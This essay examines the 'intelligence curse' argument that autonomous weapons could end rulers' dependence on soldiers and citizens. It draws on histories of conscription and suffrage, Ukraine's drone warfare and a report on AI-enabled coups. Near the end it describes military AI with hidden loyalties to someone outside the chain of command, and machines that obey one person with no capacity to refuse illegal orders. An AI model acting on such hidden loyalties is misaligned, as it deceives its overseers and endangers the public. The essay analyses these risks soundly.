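# Do autonomous militaries free states from needing citizens? The intelligence-curse argument

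## What do Drago and Laine claim about armies and citizens?

The intelligence curse is the predicted loss of governments' and companies' incentive to invest in ordinary people. They invest today largely because they need those people, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may end that need. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) gave the fullest written account of the idea in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays published online that April. Most of the series concerns jobs, taxes and wages. A smaller part argues that if machines can fight, a ruler may no longer depend on citizens to serve in the army, on soldiers to obey, or on the population not to revolt.

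### From two essays to a series

Drago and Laine developed the idea over about four months. They worked in the same office building around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. In an interview on the Limitless Podcast, a technology show, after the series came out, they recalled that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had then looked perhaps five years away rather than 20 or 50. They use OpenAI's definition of AGI, a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

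In an essay of December 28, 2024, on capital after AGI, Laine argued that AI will let capital, meaning factories and data centers as well as money, substitute for human labor almost everywhere. Owners of capital would grow stronger, and society would have less reason to care about people who have only their work to offer. Drago set out to name this effect and collect evidence for it in *The Intelligence Curse*, a January 2025 essay with the same title as the later series. Neither essay offered a worked-out remedy, and the two authors spent the next three or four months looking for one. The April series reworks both essays and adds chapters on layoffs, the social contract and remedies. It summarizes the remedies as averting AI catastrophes, diffusing AI widely and democratizing institutions. Drago has since marked the January essay as out of date.

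Hibbard (2014) raised part of this worry before Drago and Laine in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book on the design and politics of AI. The book warned that once technology can create greater-than-human intelligence, it will be hard to keep unequal wealth among people from turning into unequal intelligence.

### The general argument

Drago and Laine use "powerful actors" to mean states, corporations and bureaucracies with enough resources to shape the world other people live in. They argue that such actors care about ordinary people for two reasons. People provide a return on investment, usually as taxes or profits, and they affect the actors' hold on power, through votes in a democracy and through credible threats to those in power under other regimes.

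The series relies mostly on the first reason. A government that depends on taxes can collect more if its citizens produce more, so it builds schools and roads, runs reliable courts, and leaves people fairly free to speak and trade. These things make citizens better off and give them bargaining power, which sometimes forces concessions that cost the state money. Officials don't have to think in these terms for this to happen. On the podcast, Drago and Laine imagined kind-hearted people in feudal Europe who wanted to give everyone free healthcare, and whose country then fell to a neighbor that had spent more on its military. On this account, the liberals of 1800 did better because their values had become part of a winning strategy.

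The intelligence curse is named after the resource curse, a term from development economics for the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse government and poorer citizens than comparable countries. Many of these resource-rich countries are rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource and so need little tax from their people. Drago and Laine argue that because a better school does not bring in more oil money, the government spends what it takes to extract the oil and get it to port, and has little financial reason to spend more. They acknowledge exceptions, including Norway and Oman.

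Labor-replacing AI would put every state in this position. Drago and Laine use the term for AI that does most paid human work better, faster or more cheaply than people do. Tax would then come mainly from AI companies and the firms that use their systems. Drago and Laine write that the curse is taking hold when the revenue of rich countries starts to look like Saudi Arabia's. They note that corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of the rich countries in the OECD in 2022, while Saudi Arabia drew about 75% of its revenue from oil.

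Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse for citizens than oil. Oil pays for a government that people still have to run, whereas AI and robotics could replace the staff as well as the taxpayers. The prospect of running out of oil has also pushed some oil states to develop other industries, which need people, but AI does not run out and keeps improving. Competition makes it harder for governments to be generous, because a state that taxes its AI companies to fund a basic income for everyone could fall behind one that does not.

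Drago and Laine list three causes for the long shift toward states that care about their people: the ideas of the Enlightenment, growing wealth and better technology, and incentives. They expect AI to add to wealth, to affect ideas in some complicated way, and to turn only the incentives against ordinary people. They grant that incentives do not settle what a society does, since cultures and institutions have great inertia. But they argue that, in the long run, states must take forms that can survive against rivals. They draw this point from a model by McInnes and co-authors, whose examples include the shift from scarce bronze weapons to plentiful iron ones.

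### The passages on armies

The remarks on armies are short and lie scattered over three chapters. In none of them is the army the main subject.

In Chapter 3, Drago and Laine consider how AI affects each route by which an outsider can rise to power. Military success has hardly been such a route since Napoleon, they write, because a modern army needs a large industrial base, which favors those already in charge. AI could change this if it makes coups easier. Control over an AI army will be more centralized, since an action will no longer need the cooperation of many people. It will also be tighter, since permissions can be written into code instead of depending on social norms. They think these two changes have opposing effects on coups, so the net effect is uncertain. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that a plotter would need fewer accomplices but may be unable to command anything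 without the right permissions.

For a ruler already in office, the two changes need not conflict. Whoever holds the permissions needs fewer people to agree and faces fewer who might refuse, unless the code blocks the order. Drago and Laine's uncertainty about coups therefore does not extend to whether a sitting government could turn such an army on its own citizens.

Drago and Laine make their broadest and least supported claim in Chapter 4, where they explain why AI will outdo oil. They write that AI will entirely replace the need for humans in the "economy, military, and government bureaucracy", but give no separate reasons for the military. Elsewhere in the series they expect robotics to arrive later than AGI, which matters more for armies than for offices. If they are right, machines will be able to do the work of planners and intelligence analysts well before they can do that of infantry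 or riot police.

In the same chapter, Drago and Laine respond to Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that some autocrats with oil money built welfare states because they feared an uprising. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear will keep protecting people, because the ruler's underlying incentive stays the same and a regime that has bought off its population can return to repression later. They also argue that advanced AI will give states far more "infrastructural power", Michael Mann's term for a state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions there. Such a state could spot nearly every major threat to itself, and cheap, very effective autonomous drones could shift the balance so far that armed uprisings no longer threaten it. They conclude that autocracies with labor-replacing AI will succumb to the curse, and that democracy is probably a precondition for escaping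 it.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A remotely piloted drone does not qualify, and the difference matters because its pilot can still refuse to fire. It is unclear which side cheap drones favor. In Chapter 3, Drago and Laine allow that revolutionary tactics and cheap drones might together let a new Napoleon beat existing armies. In Chapter 4, they say cheap drones protect the state from rebels. Both may be possible, since the state could own better drones or more of them, but Drago and Laine do not say what would determine the outcome.

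In Chapter 5, Drago and Laine write that under the present social contract, citizens can remove leaders who fail them, because leaders "cannot have an economy or a military without the people".

In the series, Drago and Laine never discuss conscription, the size of armies, or what governments have given citizens in exchange for fighting. The claim that drones will end the state's dependence on mass conscription, and with it a source of popular power, is a reconstruction from the passages above. It is a fair one because those passages contain each part of the claim, but Drago and Laine don't put the parts together themselves.

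Their other writing and interviews go somewhat further. Laine's December 2024 essay discusses the leverage people hold over states, which the April series leaves out. Laine argues that governments today cannot ignore a strike in a vital industry or a coup threat from within the armed forces, because they rule only with the support of some part of the people. Once AI can do the work behind both the economy and the army, governments can ignore such pressure.

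Laine gave the fullest version of the argument on the Limitless Podcast (the transcript labels both guests as Drago, but a host credits the point to Laine). Dictators, Laine said, have always faced one limit, which is that they cannot do everything themselves. They need a bureaucracy and an army to go along with them, and they live in constant fear that those same people will overthrow them. An AI bureaucracy and an AI military would remove that limit, and totalitarian rule could become more total than it has ever been. When a host later suggested that people could keep AI systems from gaining power of their own, Drago and Laine replied that their argument doesn't require the systems to have any. They are worried about a few humans who no longer need the many people that totalitarian states have relied on to do the oppressing.

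In a January essay, Drago wrote that people in healthy democracies could vote their way out of the curse. A reader commented that democracy itself depends on the "economic and military relevance of masses of people", and will no longer be the stable form of government once that relevance is gone. Drago and Laine treat votes and threats as two separate ways for people to affect a ruler's hold on power. If the reader is right, votes depend on the capacity to threaten, and democracies are exposed to the curse too.

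### The argument in steps, and the three checks

Put together, the passages yield an argument of this form:

1. Rulers treat ordinary people well largely because they need things from them.
2. One of those things is force. Rulers need citizens to fight foreign enemies, they need soldiers and police to carry out orders at home, and they have to avoid provoking a revolt that they might lose.
3. AI and autonomous weapons will let rulers fight, enforce orders and put down revolts without the help of citizens.
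4. When the need for people ends, so does the incentive to treat them well, and over time incentives prevail over inherited values and institutions.
5. A ruler with an autonomous military will therefore be free to neglect or repress the population.

The first and fourth steps belong to the general thesis, and the second and third are the military part. The military part alone is not enough to free a state from needing its citizens. A government with a fully automated army that lives on income tax still needs a working population, and has reason to keep it healthy and educated. On the podcast, Drago and Laine described the reverse case, in which people keep roughly their present wages but lose political power because AI handles energy, computing and military competition, the things states worry about most.

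The fourth step is the hardest to test. When a host asked why people could not simply agree on a better social contract, Drago and Laine pointed to the American colonies. Britain tried to impose its terms there but lacked the power to enforce them, so the Americans wrote their own. On this view, a social contract lasts when it is backed by a power that can resist attempts to override it.

The second step bundles together three different checks on rulers, and they could fail at different times or not at all.

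Conscription brings to mind one check on rulers, the bargain over service. A ruler who needs large numbers of citizens to fight foreign enemies must offer them something in return. The sentence in Chapter 5 about leaders who cannot have a military without the people supports this most directly, and the bronze and iron example gives some support. The check worked in the past only if mass armies, which enlist a large share of the population, won ordinary people rights or benefits they would not otherwise have had. Whether it is now ending depends on how many people modern wars still require.

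Refusal of orders works on a smaller scale. Soldiers and police may decline to act against their own people or their constitution, and a few thousand of them in the right place may be enough. A country can abolish the draft and keep this check, since professional soldiers can refuse too. Chapter 3 supports this argument by describing an army that no longer needs large numbers of people to go along, as do Laine's remarks on dictators. Other writers have taken up the same point. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might lose influence step by step as AI takes over their roles, lists the security apparatus among three ways citizens contribute to the state. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies that thesis to armed forces and raises the question of whether AI systems in control of dangerous weapons can leave room for human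 disobedience. Testing the argument requires evidence of cases in which refusal stopped a ruler, and evidence on whether machines are replacing the particular people who would refuse. Drones that replace artillery crews at the front, for example, do not replace the police who face crowds in the capital.

The last check is the threat of revolt, since a population that suffers badly enough may rise up and win. Drago and Laine address this check more openly than the other two, in the Chapter 4 passage on surveillance and drones. On the podcast, they called revolution in autocracies "kind of off the table" once AI is advanced. They also described China's present government as responsive in many ways because it fears revolution and the loss of its legitimacy, so they think the check works now. Their written claim about drones is more careful than the spoken one, saying only that such weapons "could"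 have this effect. To support it, one would have to show that uprisings succeed or fail mainly by force of arms, and that autonomous weapons help governments more than they help rebels.

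## Did mass armies give ordinary people political power?

The idea that people win rights by fighting is much older than the intelligence-curse argument. The German sociologist Max Weber held that democracy has a military basis everywhere, because communities that needed ordinary men to fight had to arm them, and political power went with the weapons. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) opens with that passage and lists cases that seem to support it. It dates the vote for all adults to 1918 in Austria and Sweden, and to 1919 in Germany and the Netherlands. But Sweden and the Netherlands stayed out of the First World War, so the dates alone are weak evidence that fighting won people the vote.

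Whether military service gave people political power also depended on what they received for it. The vote gives soldiers part of the ruler's power to make decisions, while a pension is income that the ruler can stop paying.

### Why a ruler would trade rights for soldiers

Charles Tilly, a historical sociologist, gave the best-known account of how war shaped European states. Rulers with armed rivals needed money, supplies and men. They took these from their own populations, which meant building administrations and, where people resisted, bargaining with them. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* disputes the starting point, arguing that leaders also compete with rivals at home and so gather all the resources they can, whatever the foreign threat. This challenges Tilly's explanation for why states took so much, but leaves open why some gave rights in return.

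Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in *Anarchy as Architect*, model the pressure from rivals more generally. In their model, a state's survival depends on how well its internal organization suits the weapons of the day. Drago and Laine's point that states must take forms that can survive rests on this model. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, had made a related argument that sovereign territorial states had a greater capacity to wage war because their economies were more rational. The bronze and iron example shows how such pressure might affect ordinary people. Bronze requires tin, which is rare, so a small group could hold most of the good weapons. Iron ore is common, and once iron weapons were cheap, a state that won over its farmers could field a larger army than one that shut them out. By the same logic, inclusive states lose their advantage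 if the best weapons become ones that a few people can own and operate.

Gunpowder shows how hard it is to predict politics from weapons. In a discussion of bronze and iron on Broadstreet, a political economy blog, a reader asked whether guns had worked the same way. The reply was that firearms should in theory have spread power, while cannons should have concentrated it because they cost so much. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online forum essay, connects modern democracy to weapons that made large numbers of infantry decisive. One commenter objected that longbows, pikes and guns had ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500 without bringing democracy. Another thought that soldiers gain power by being skilled and prosperous enough to organize, like the heavy infantry of Athens, rather than by being numerous. If so, interchangeable conscripts had less leverage than the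 theory implies, and a small class of skilled drone pilots might have more.

None of this explains why people who hold power would give it away. Ticchi and Vindigni try to explain this with a model from game theory. In the model, a rich minority rules, and everyone else serves in the army when war comes. The army wins only if enough soldiers fight hard. Fighting hard is a burden on them, and their rulers cannot perfectly observe whether they do it. Conscription can therefore fill the army without ensuring that soldiers fight hard. If the army loses, everyone permanently loses a fixed share of their income. The elite can offer nothing and lose the war, promise to share income, or promise the vote.

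A promise of money is hard to believe because the elite will be tempted to break it once peace returns. Ticchi and Vindigni distinguish an unstable peace just after a war, when another war is fairly likely, from a stable peace, when the danger is small. In the unstable peace, the elite honors a wartime promise to extend the vote because it still fears that citizens will refuse to fight next time. That reform is permanent, so voters can make the elite keep sharing income when stable peace arrives and it would like to stop.

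What the citizens get depends on how much a defeat would cost and how much effort fighting takes:

- If defeat would cost little, the elite concedes nothing.
- If it would cost a great deal, the elite can credibly promise money, because it would lose so much by breaking its word. It keeps political power.
- In between, the elite concedes the vote, provided that fighting is costly enough to the soldiers that they require a large reward.

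Ticchi and Vindigni's theory explains democracy by mass armies, but it also predicts that some mass armies will lead to welfare without votes. It applies only to armies that conscript much of the population, not to professional forces. Their model explains how citizens gain the vote, but it assumes that democracy is permanent. It therefore doesn't address whether citizens could lose the vote once the army no longer needs them, as Drago and Laine's argument requires.

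Rulers can also motivate soldiers without giving them the vote. Alesina, Reich and Riboni, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), argue that elites who switched from mercenaries to conscripts provided public goods, took less for themselves, and tried to make the population more alike through nation-building. Conscripts taught at school to love the nation may fight hard even if they can't vote.

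### When mass armies appeared, and what they did to taxes

Mass armies existed for a fairly brief period. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, assembled figures on army size and the share of the population under arms for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They argue that transport limited the size of armies. Before railways, soldiers could walk to a battlefield, but their supplies had to travel by wagon or come from the surrounding land, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Railways made it possible to supply an army of that size, and the telegraph made it possible to command one. In the late 20th century, guided missiles could deliver explosives precisely from a distance, which made large numbers of soldiers less useful.

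Onorato and colleagues looked for shifts in army size at three dates, allowing for lasting differences between countries. Armies grew sharply after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in combat, and shrank after 1970, around the time cruise missiles were developed. They found no significant rise after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution's "nation in arms" with creating the mass army. They then added each country's length of railway and whether it had cruise missiles, along with controls such as population, income and political regime. Countries with more railway mobilized more people, those with cruise missiles mobilized fewer, and the shifts after 1859 and 1970 were no longer statistically significant.

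The railway result is more secure than the missile result. Governments that expected war tended to take control of their railways but, with few exceptions, did not build more track, so plans for big armies are unlikely to explain the long railways. Onorato and colleagues could not rule out that governments bought missiles because they already wanted smaller armies. Still, great powers were reducing their armies decades before AI could have been the cause. If political rights depended on mass armies, those rights should have come under strain from about 1970.

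Taxes on the rich are easier to measure than political power, and the evidence that they were part of a wartime bargain is fairly good. When poor men risk their lives, they and their families can demand that the rich contribute their wealth. Scheve and Stasavage's *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010) challenges the usual view that elections and workers' parties produced progressive taxes. Mass warfare did more than electoral democracy to bring about progressive taxation, according to a summary by the political science site Good Authority of that article and a companion paper on estate taxes in 19 countries over two centuries.

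Juliana Londoño Vélez reached the same conclusion using long-run data on top income tax rates in a large sample of OECD countries. Wars in which more than 2% of the population served caused substantial increases in those rates, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015). Some of the data came from Scheve and Stasavage, so the studies are not fully independent.

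Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and concluded that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. The rich expect to lose wealth in a war, so they press for lower taxes on themselves while conscripts press for higher ones. Lukas Haffert, in *War mobilization or war destruction?*, adds that the effect was weaker in countries where the world wars had badly damaged factories and other capital, because governments there worried about paying for reconstruction.

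The tax studies also raise a problem for Ticchi and Vindigni's model, in which soldiers value the vote because a democracy always taxes the rich heavily. Scheve and Stasavage's later book found no significant increase in top income or inheritance tax rates in the ten years after countries adopted universal male suffrage, according to New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation*. In 1900, advanced economies where all men could vote had lower top income tax rates, on average, than those where they could not. Wartime service seems to have brought ordinary people money more directly than through the vote. That supports the claim that rulers treat people better when they need them to fight, but gives less support to the claim that fighting made people powerful.

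### Armies without votes, and votes without armies

Prussia is the clearest case of a mass army under an autocracy. After Napoleon defeated Prussia at Jena in 1806, its government abolished serfdom, created elected municipal bodies and began conscription. A law of 1814 required men to serve three years on active duty, two in the reserve and fourteen in the militia. Under Bismarck, the German government introduced sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance over the next two years and pensions in 1889. All men could vote for the national parliament from 1871, but real power lay with a federal council that Prussia controlled, and Prussia's own voting system favored the rich.

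Ticchi and Vindigni explain this by Germany's exposed position in the middle of Europe. The elite would have lost so much in a defeat that it could make believable promises of welfare and keep its power. The sea made Britain and the United States safer, which puts them in the middle range of danger, where elites concede the vote. The explanation fits these cases, but Ticchi and Vindigni had no independent measure of the threat to each country. France is harder to explain this way. It shared a land border with Germany and had just lost a war to it, yet it became a democratic republic in the 1870s while returning to universal conscription.

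Some 20th-century dictatorships raised mass armies without giving ordinary people political power. The Soviet Union had one of the largest conscript armies in history, but the soldiers who won the war in 1945 did not gain free elections. North Korea makes its conscripts serve far longer than any democracy does and allows them no choice of ruler. The historian Götz Aly has called Nazi Germany an "accommodating dictatorship" that gave tax breaks to the masses. Buggeln examines this thesis in *Was Nazi Germany an "Accommodating Dictatorship"?* by comparing wartime taxes across countries. If Aly is right, even the Nazi regime saw a need to pay for popular support, and it could do so without giving up any power.

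Voting rights also expanded without conscription. Britain widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 with no conscription and no war on the scale of the Napoleonic Wars. Ticchi and Vindigni concede that their theory does not cover these reforms, and cite other economists who attribute them to fear of revolution or to conflict between landowners and commercial classes. In 1910, Finland's electorate was 45% of its population, the highest share among the European countries for which Ticchi and Vindigni give figures. The Finns had won this wide franchise in 1906, after a general strike, when the Russian Empire was not conscripting them.

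Britain in 1918 fits the bargain much better. It had mobilized 6.2 million men, or 13% of its population, and had turned to conscription after very heavy losses. Near the end of the war, Parliament gave the vote to all adult men and many women, raising the number of qualified voters from 8 million to 21 million. But big wars also weaken governments and radicalize people, so the timing doesn't show whether reform came from gratitude, need or fear. In Germany, for example, the Kaiser promised in 1917 to grant equal suffrage after the war, as the bargain would predict, but democracy arrived in 1919, after a defeat that had created a serious threat of revolution. Ticchi and Vindigni think Germany might have democratized after a victory as well, but the evidence doesn't show whether it would have.

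American history provides the best evidence that a group can win rights through service and then lose them. Congress passed the Fifteenth Amendment in 1869, and its Republican supporters argued that Black men had earned the vote as soldiers in the Civil War. Southern states later took the vote away from most of them in practice. One effective method was the white primary, which barred Black voters from the contest that usually decided who took office. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1944, during another war that required mass service, and a *New York Times* reporter linked the decision to the common sacrifices of wartime. This sequence fits Drago and Laine's argument, which would predict that rights widen when the state needs soldiers and shrink when it does not. Other causes also contributed, including the end of federal enforcement in the South.

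War work could give people as much political leverage as fighting. In 1918 President Woodrow Wilson asked the Senate to support women's suffrage as a war measure, arguing that the country could not have fought without women's services. Suffragists threatened to reduce their efforts if women did not get the vote. Their leverage came from women's work in factories and homes, so an army of machines would not have removed it unless machines had done that work too.

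### What happened when democracies ended the draft

The United States stopped drafting men in 1973, and its democracy did not weaken, at least in the following decades. Elections continued, power changed hands, and Black Americans kept the voting rights they had regained in the 1960s. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and also stayed democratic. This suggests that citizens did not keep their political rights only because the army might need them.

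One explanation of American democracy during the Cold War implies the opposite of the bargain, that needing fewer soldiers helped protect democracy. *How Has War Shaped American Democracy?* (Crawford and Evangelista, 2025) recounts the political scientist Harold Lasswell's 1941 fear of the "garrison state", in which constant preparation for war gives power to specialists in violence and pushes elections and parliaments aside. Aaron Friedberg, another political scientist, argued that the United States avoided this partly because it relied on nuclear weapons instead of mobilizing massive conventional forces. The Soviet Union mobilized on a larger scale and did become a garrison state.

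Drago and Laine have a reasonable reply. After 1973 the American government still needed citizens as workers, taxpayers and possible soldiers, and in 1980 it resumed registering young men in case it had to draft them again. The end of the draft removed only one of several reasons to keep citizens content, whereas labor-replacing AI would remove most of them at once. This reply defends the general argument but weakens the military part, because if work and taxes were enough to keep democracy going for half a century, military service is not essential to it.

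The top federal income tax rate did fall, from 70% in 1973 to 28% in 1988. Scheve and Stasavage's account of wartime fairness offers one possible reason, which is that a country that no longer asks the poor to risk their lives has lost an argument for taxing the rich. Slow growth, inflation and a change in economic ideas may also explain the fall, and evidence from a single country cannot show which mattered most. Still, people kept the vote while taxes on the rich fell, which suggests that material concessions are easier to reverse than political ones.

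A better test would be a state that doesn't need its people to fight or work. Miguel Centeno's study of Latin America, which Ticchi and Vindigni quote, describes something close to this. Centeno writes that the state "did not need the population, as soldiers or even as future workers" and so could exclude it. The region had few wars in the 20th century, and democracy was slow to develop. This is the outcome Drago and Laine fear. Yet Brazil returned to elected civilian government in 1985 and Chile in 1990, neither after a mass war, so low military need did not permanently exclude their people from power.

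### A worked example

Suppose the bargain did work as Ticchi and Vindigni describe. To use invented numbers, say victory is worth 100 to the elite and it loses 20 by conceding the vote. The elite then concedes if motivated citizens raise its chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. Machines would end the bargain if they reduced that increase to less than 20 points.

| Situation | Chance of victory without motivated citizens | Chance with them | Value of their contribution | Does the elite concede the vote? |
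|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 0.3 | 0.6 | 30 | Yes |
| Machines replace citizens | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10 | No |
| Machines and citizens strengthen each other | 0.5 | 0.8 | 30 | Yes |

In both cases with machines, the army has a 0.5 chance of winning without citizens. The elite decides differently because citizens raise that chance to 0.6 in one case and 0.8 in the other. Drago and Laine's argument therefore requires machines that replace citizens in war, because machines that only make armies stronger could leave the bargain intact.

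The elite also has more reason to concede the vote when victory is worth more. If victory were worth 250 instead of 100, citizens who raised the chance of winning by only 10 points would be worth 25, and the elite would concede the vote even though machines did most of the fighting. But if pensions and patriotic schooling could secure the same effort at a cost of only 5, the elite would choose them in every row of the table and keep its power, much as Prussia's rulers did.

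## Can machines replace soldiers, and soldiers' power to refuse orders?

In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village in the Kharkiv region, with ground and aerial drones, without sending soldiers alongside them. Drago and Laine's argument requires machines to replace soldiers in battle, and this attack is the best-documented early attempt to do so.

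Officers of the brigade described the assault in The Counteroffensive's *Inside the first ever all-drone assault by Ukraine*. Their commander gave them a week to organize it. They rehearsed three times and began moving the drones to their starting points 48 hours before the attack. About 30 drones took part, including about six ground vehicles that carried machine guns or explosives, small aerial drones (one with an assault rifle), and large copters that dropped munitions. The fighting lasted an hour or two, and intercepted Russian messages showed panic.

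Just under 100 soldiers took part from a distance. Each drone had its own pilot, and the other soldiers planned the attack or handled supplies and support. Infantry then rushed in and secured the position. Severini's (2026) *War by Other Means*, an essay on robotic warfare in Palladium magazine, omits the infantry and says the machines set up a defensive perimeter themselves. The officers were closer to the event than Severini, and the difference matters because holding ground takes many soldiers. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Conducts the First-Ever Assault Done Exclusively with Drones*, which also draws on interviews with the planners, concludes that nobody has yet made a product that can replace human soldiers.

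### How far replacement has gone

Ukraine has since made ground robots routine. They completed a record 31,398 missions in October 2026, more than four times the January figure (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). Most of these were supply runs, because small Russian drones have made the roads near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95% of robot tasks involve supplies or evacuation, and only 2% are combat (Bidochko, 2026, *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*). The brigade says it now uses robots for all its battlefield evacuations.

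Ground robots do not greatly reduce the number of personnel an army needs, because people steer most of them remotely, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026). Remote control does let the operator survive when the vehicle is destroyed. Bidochko writes that each additional drone generally requires another operator, and cites a robotics executive's estimate that at most 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Most of those sold as autonomous follow set paths or avoid simple obstacles while a person makes the important decisions. The robots also need constant repair and replacement. One brigade reported losing two to five a day in late 2025.

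Severini writes that both sides in this war have used fully autonomous drones and that these have killed soldiers. Jamming gives both armies a strong reason to build more, because an autonomous drone can operate without a radio link to a pilot.

Some Ukrainian commanders expect robots to replace infantry as well as drivers. Andriy Biletskyi, who leads the 3rd Army Corps, has argued that units using ground robots well could need up to 30% fewer frontline infantry by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80% fewer. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports his forecast and some evidence for it, including a robot with a machine gun that reportedly held a position for about 45 days. But it also quotes an officer saying that in some conditions the robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. Soldiers still have to clear trenches and buildings.

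In a larger attempt in November 2026, Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots at Russian lines near Lyman, according to Russian sources cited in Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Axe (2026) writes in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that no soldiers went with them and that Russian drones defeated the attack. Axe thinks the next attempt might get through, because Ukraine is building these robots by the tens of thousands.

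### Why governments still want conscripts

Ukraine is still badly short of soldiers. Some units are at half strength, and the army has too few troops to exploit the advantages its drones create, according to Kullab (2026), in *Ukraine faces a shortage of troops to relieve tired fighters*. For now, drones and infantry strengthen each other, and as long as they do, soldiers keep their bargaining power.

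The Ukrainian government is still bargaining with its soldiers. In June 2026 it introduced financial incentives and fixed-term contracts, with six months away from duty at the end, hoping to slow desertions (The Irish Times, *Ukraine’s army reforms aim to tackle chronic manpower shortage and exhaustion*, 2026). *Promised discharge, but no trust* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that only about 8,600 people signed contracts in the first four months, because troops did not trust the promised discharge. Ticchi and Vindigni's model would lead one to expect that distrust.

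A shortage of people also explains why Ukraine uses so many robots. Severini argues that a state with few people to spare will accept a robot that fights worse than a soldier, and that Russia, which can mobilize more men but has less access to advanced electronics, may prefer to send soldiers. If so, the countries that automate first will often be those whose governments still badly need people.

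Other European governments have been widening conscription:

- **Croatia:** Parliament voted in October 2025 to restore compulsory service, which the country had suspended in 2008. Conscripts do two months of basic training.
- **Denmark:** Women who turn 18 after July 1, 2025 enter the draft lottery alongside men. The government also decided to lengthen service from four months to eleven.
- **Germany:** A law passed in December 2025 obliges young men to fill in a questionnaire about their fitness and willingness to serve, with compulsory medical examinations to follow. Service stays voluntary unless parliament votes for a draft.

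Ukraine lowered the minimum age at which it drafts men from 27 to 25 in 2024. Defense ministries evidently do not expect machines to make recruits unnecessary within the next several years. But their plans are weak evidence about the much more capable AI that Drago and Laine have in mind, and their recruitment programs are far smaller than those that raised the mass armies of 1914 or 1940.

The United States is instead reorganizing its military around the machines. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. In December 2026, DefenseScoop reported on an internal memo, dated November 30, that set the goal of the command starting work by October 2027.

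### Why rulers have depended on their guards

The philosopher David Hume argued in 1741 that even tyrants depend on the willingness of the men who guard them. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, he asked how a few people can govern many, when the many are always stronger. His answer was that governments rest on opinion, meaning people's belief that the government benefits them or has a right to rule. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive ordinary subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

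In *On Violence* (1970), the political theorist Hannah Arendt used "power" to mean people's ability to act together and "violence" to mean the use of instruments to coerce. She argued that no government has ever rested on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. Only robot soldiers, she wrote, "could change this fundamental ascendancy of power over violence", by letting one person with a button destroy anyone at will.

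In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers brought down the Russian monarchy by turning against it. On February 26, by the old Russian calendar, troops fired on demonstrators and killed dozens. The next morning a detachment of the Volynsky Regiment, which had done some of the shooting, refused to go out again. Its men killed their commander and went to nearby barracks to win over other regiments. Tens of thousands of soldiers had joined them by nightfall, and Tsar Nicholas II abdicated within days.

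In Beijing in 1989, enough soldiers obeyed orders for the government to survive a general's refusal. In May, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his 38th Group Army against the protesters in and around Tiananmen Square. The Chinese leadership removed him, and a court-martial later sent him to prison. Other officers led the 38th into the city alongside units from other parts of the country, and on the night of June 3 the troops opened fire on the crowds, killing hundreds of people at the least.

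Xu far outranked the men who started the Petrograd mutiny, but his refusal did not spread. Governments can survive refusals as long as they can find other units that will obey. A modest number of reliable machines could therefore help a ruler a great deal, even if most of the army remained human.

Ukraine's experience may understate how useful machines would be against a state's own citizens. Ground robots at the front often fail because of mud, craters, jamming and enemy drones, and they would face few of these obstacles against a crowd on a paved street. Searching homes and making arrests would be harder to automate, so machines might replace the soldiers who fire on crowds long before they replace the police who control a city day to day.

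### Coups without human supporters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, an organization that researches the transition to advanced AI, develops Arendt's worry in detail. It argues that coups are rare in established democracies partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Someone planning a coup has to persuade enough soldiers to help and must worry about the rest. If AI could fully replace soldiers and the machines obeyed one person, that person would no longer have to persuade anyone.

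A coup plotter would not need to automate the whole military, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. But the argument assumes AI far beyond today's, able to outperform top human experts and control robots that can do all of a soldier's work.

Forethought describes several ways a democracy could end up buying weapons loyal to its leader without anyone planning a coup. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can reasonably ask that weapons obey presidential orders. A military that fears falling behind a rival may deploy systems before anyone has settled what they should do if the president's orders conflict with the law. Officers also may not want machines to judge whether an order is legal. Military AI today is designed to follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping its use legal. Removing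 those operators without changing the machines would leave nothing in the system able to refuse an illegal order.

Forethought also discusses hidden loyalties, in which an AI system appears to serve the military but serves someone outside the chain of command. Such a system would threaten the ruler as well as the public, which gives rulers a selfish reason to support outside inspection of military AI.

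### Can a few overseers do what thousands of soldiers did?

An obvious reply is that some people will always be involved. They authorize the weapons, write the software, deliver the parts and repair the damage, and any of them could refuse. This reply is strong at present. The soldiers behind the Lyptsi assault could have stopped it, and an army that loses several robots a day cannot fight for long without mechanics.

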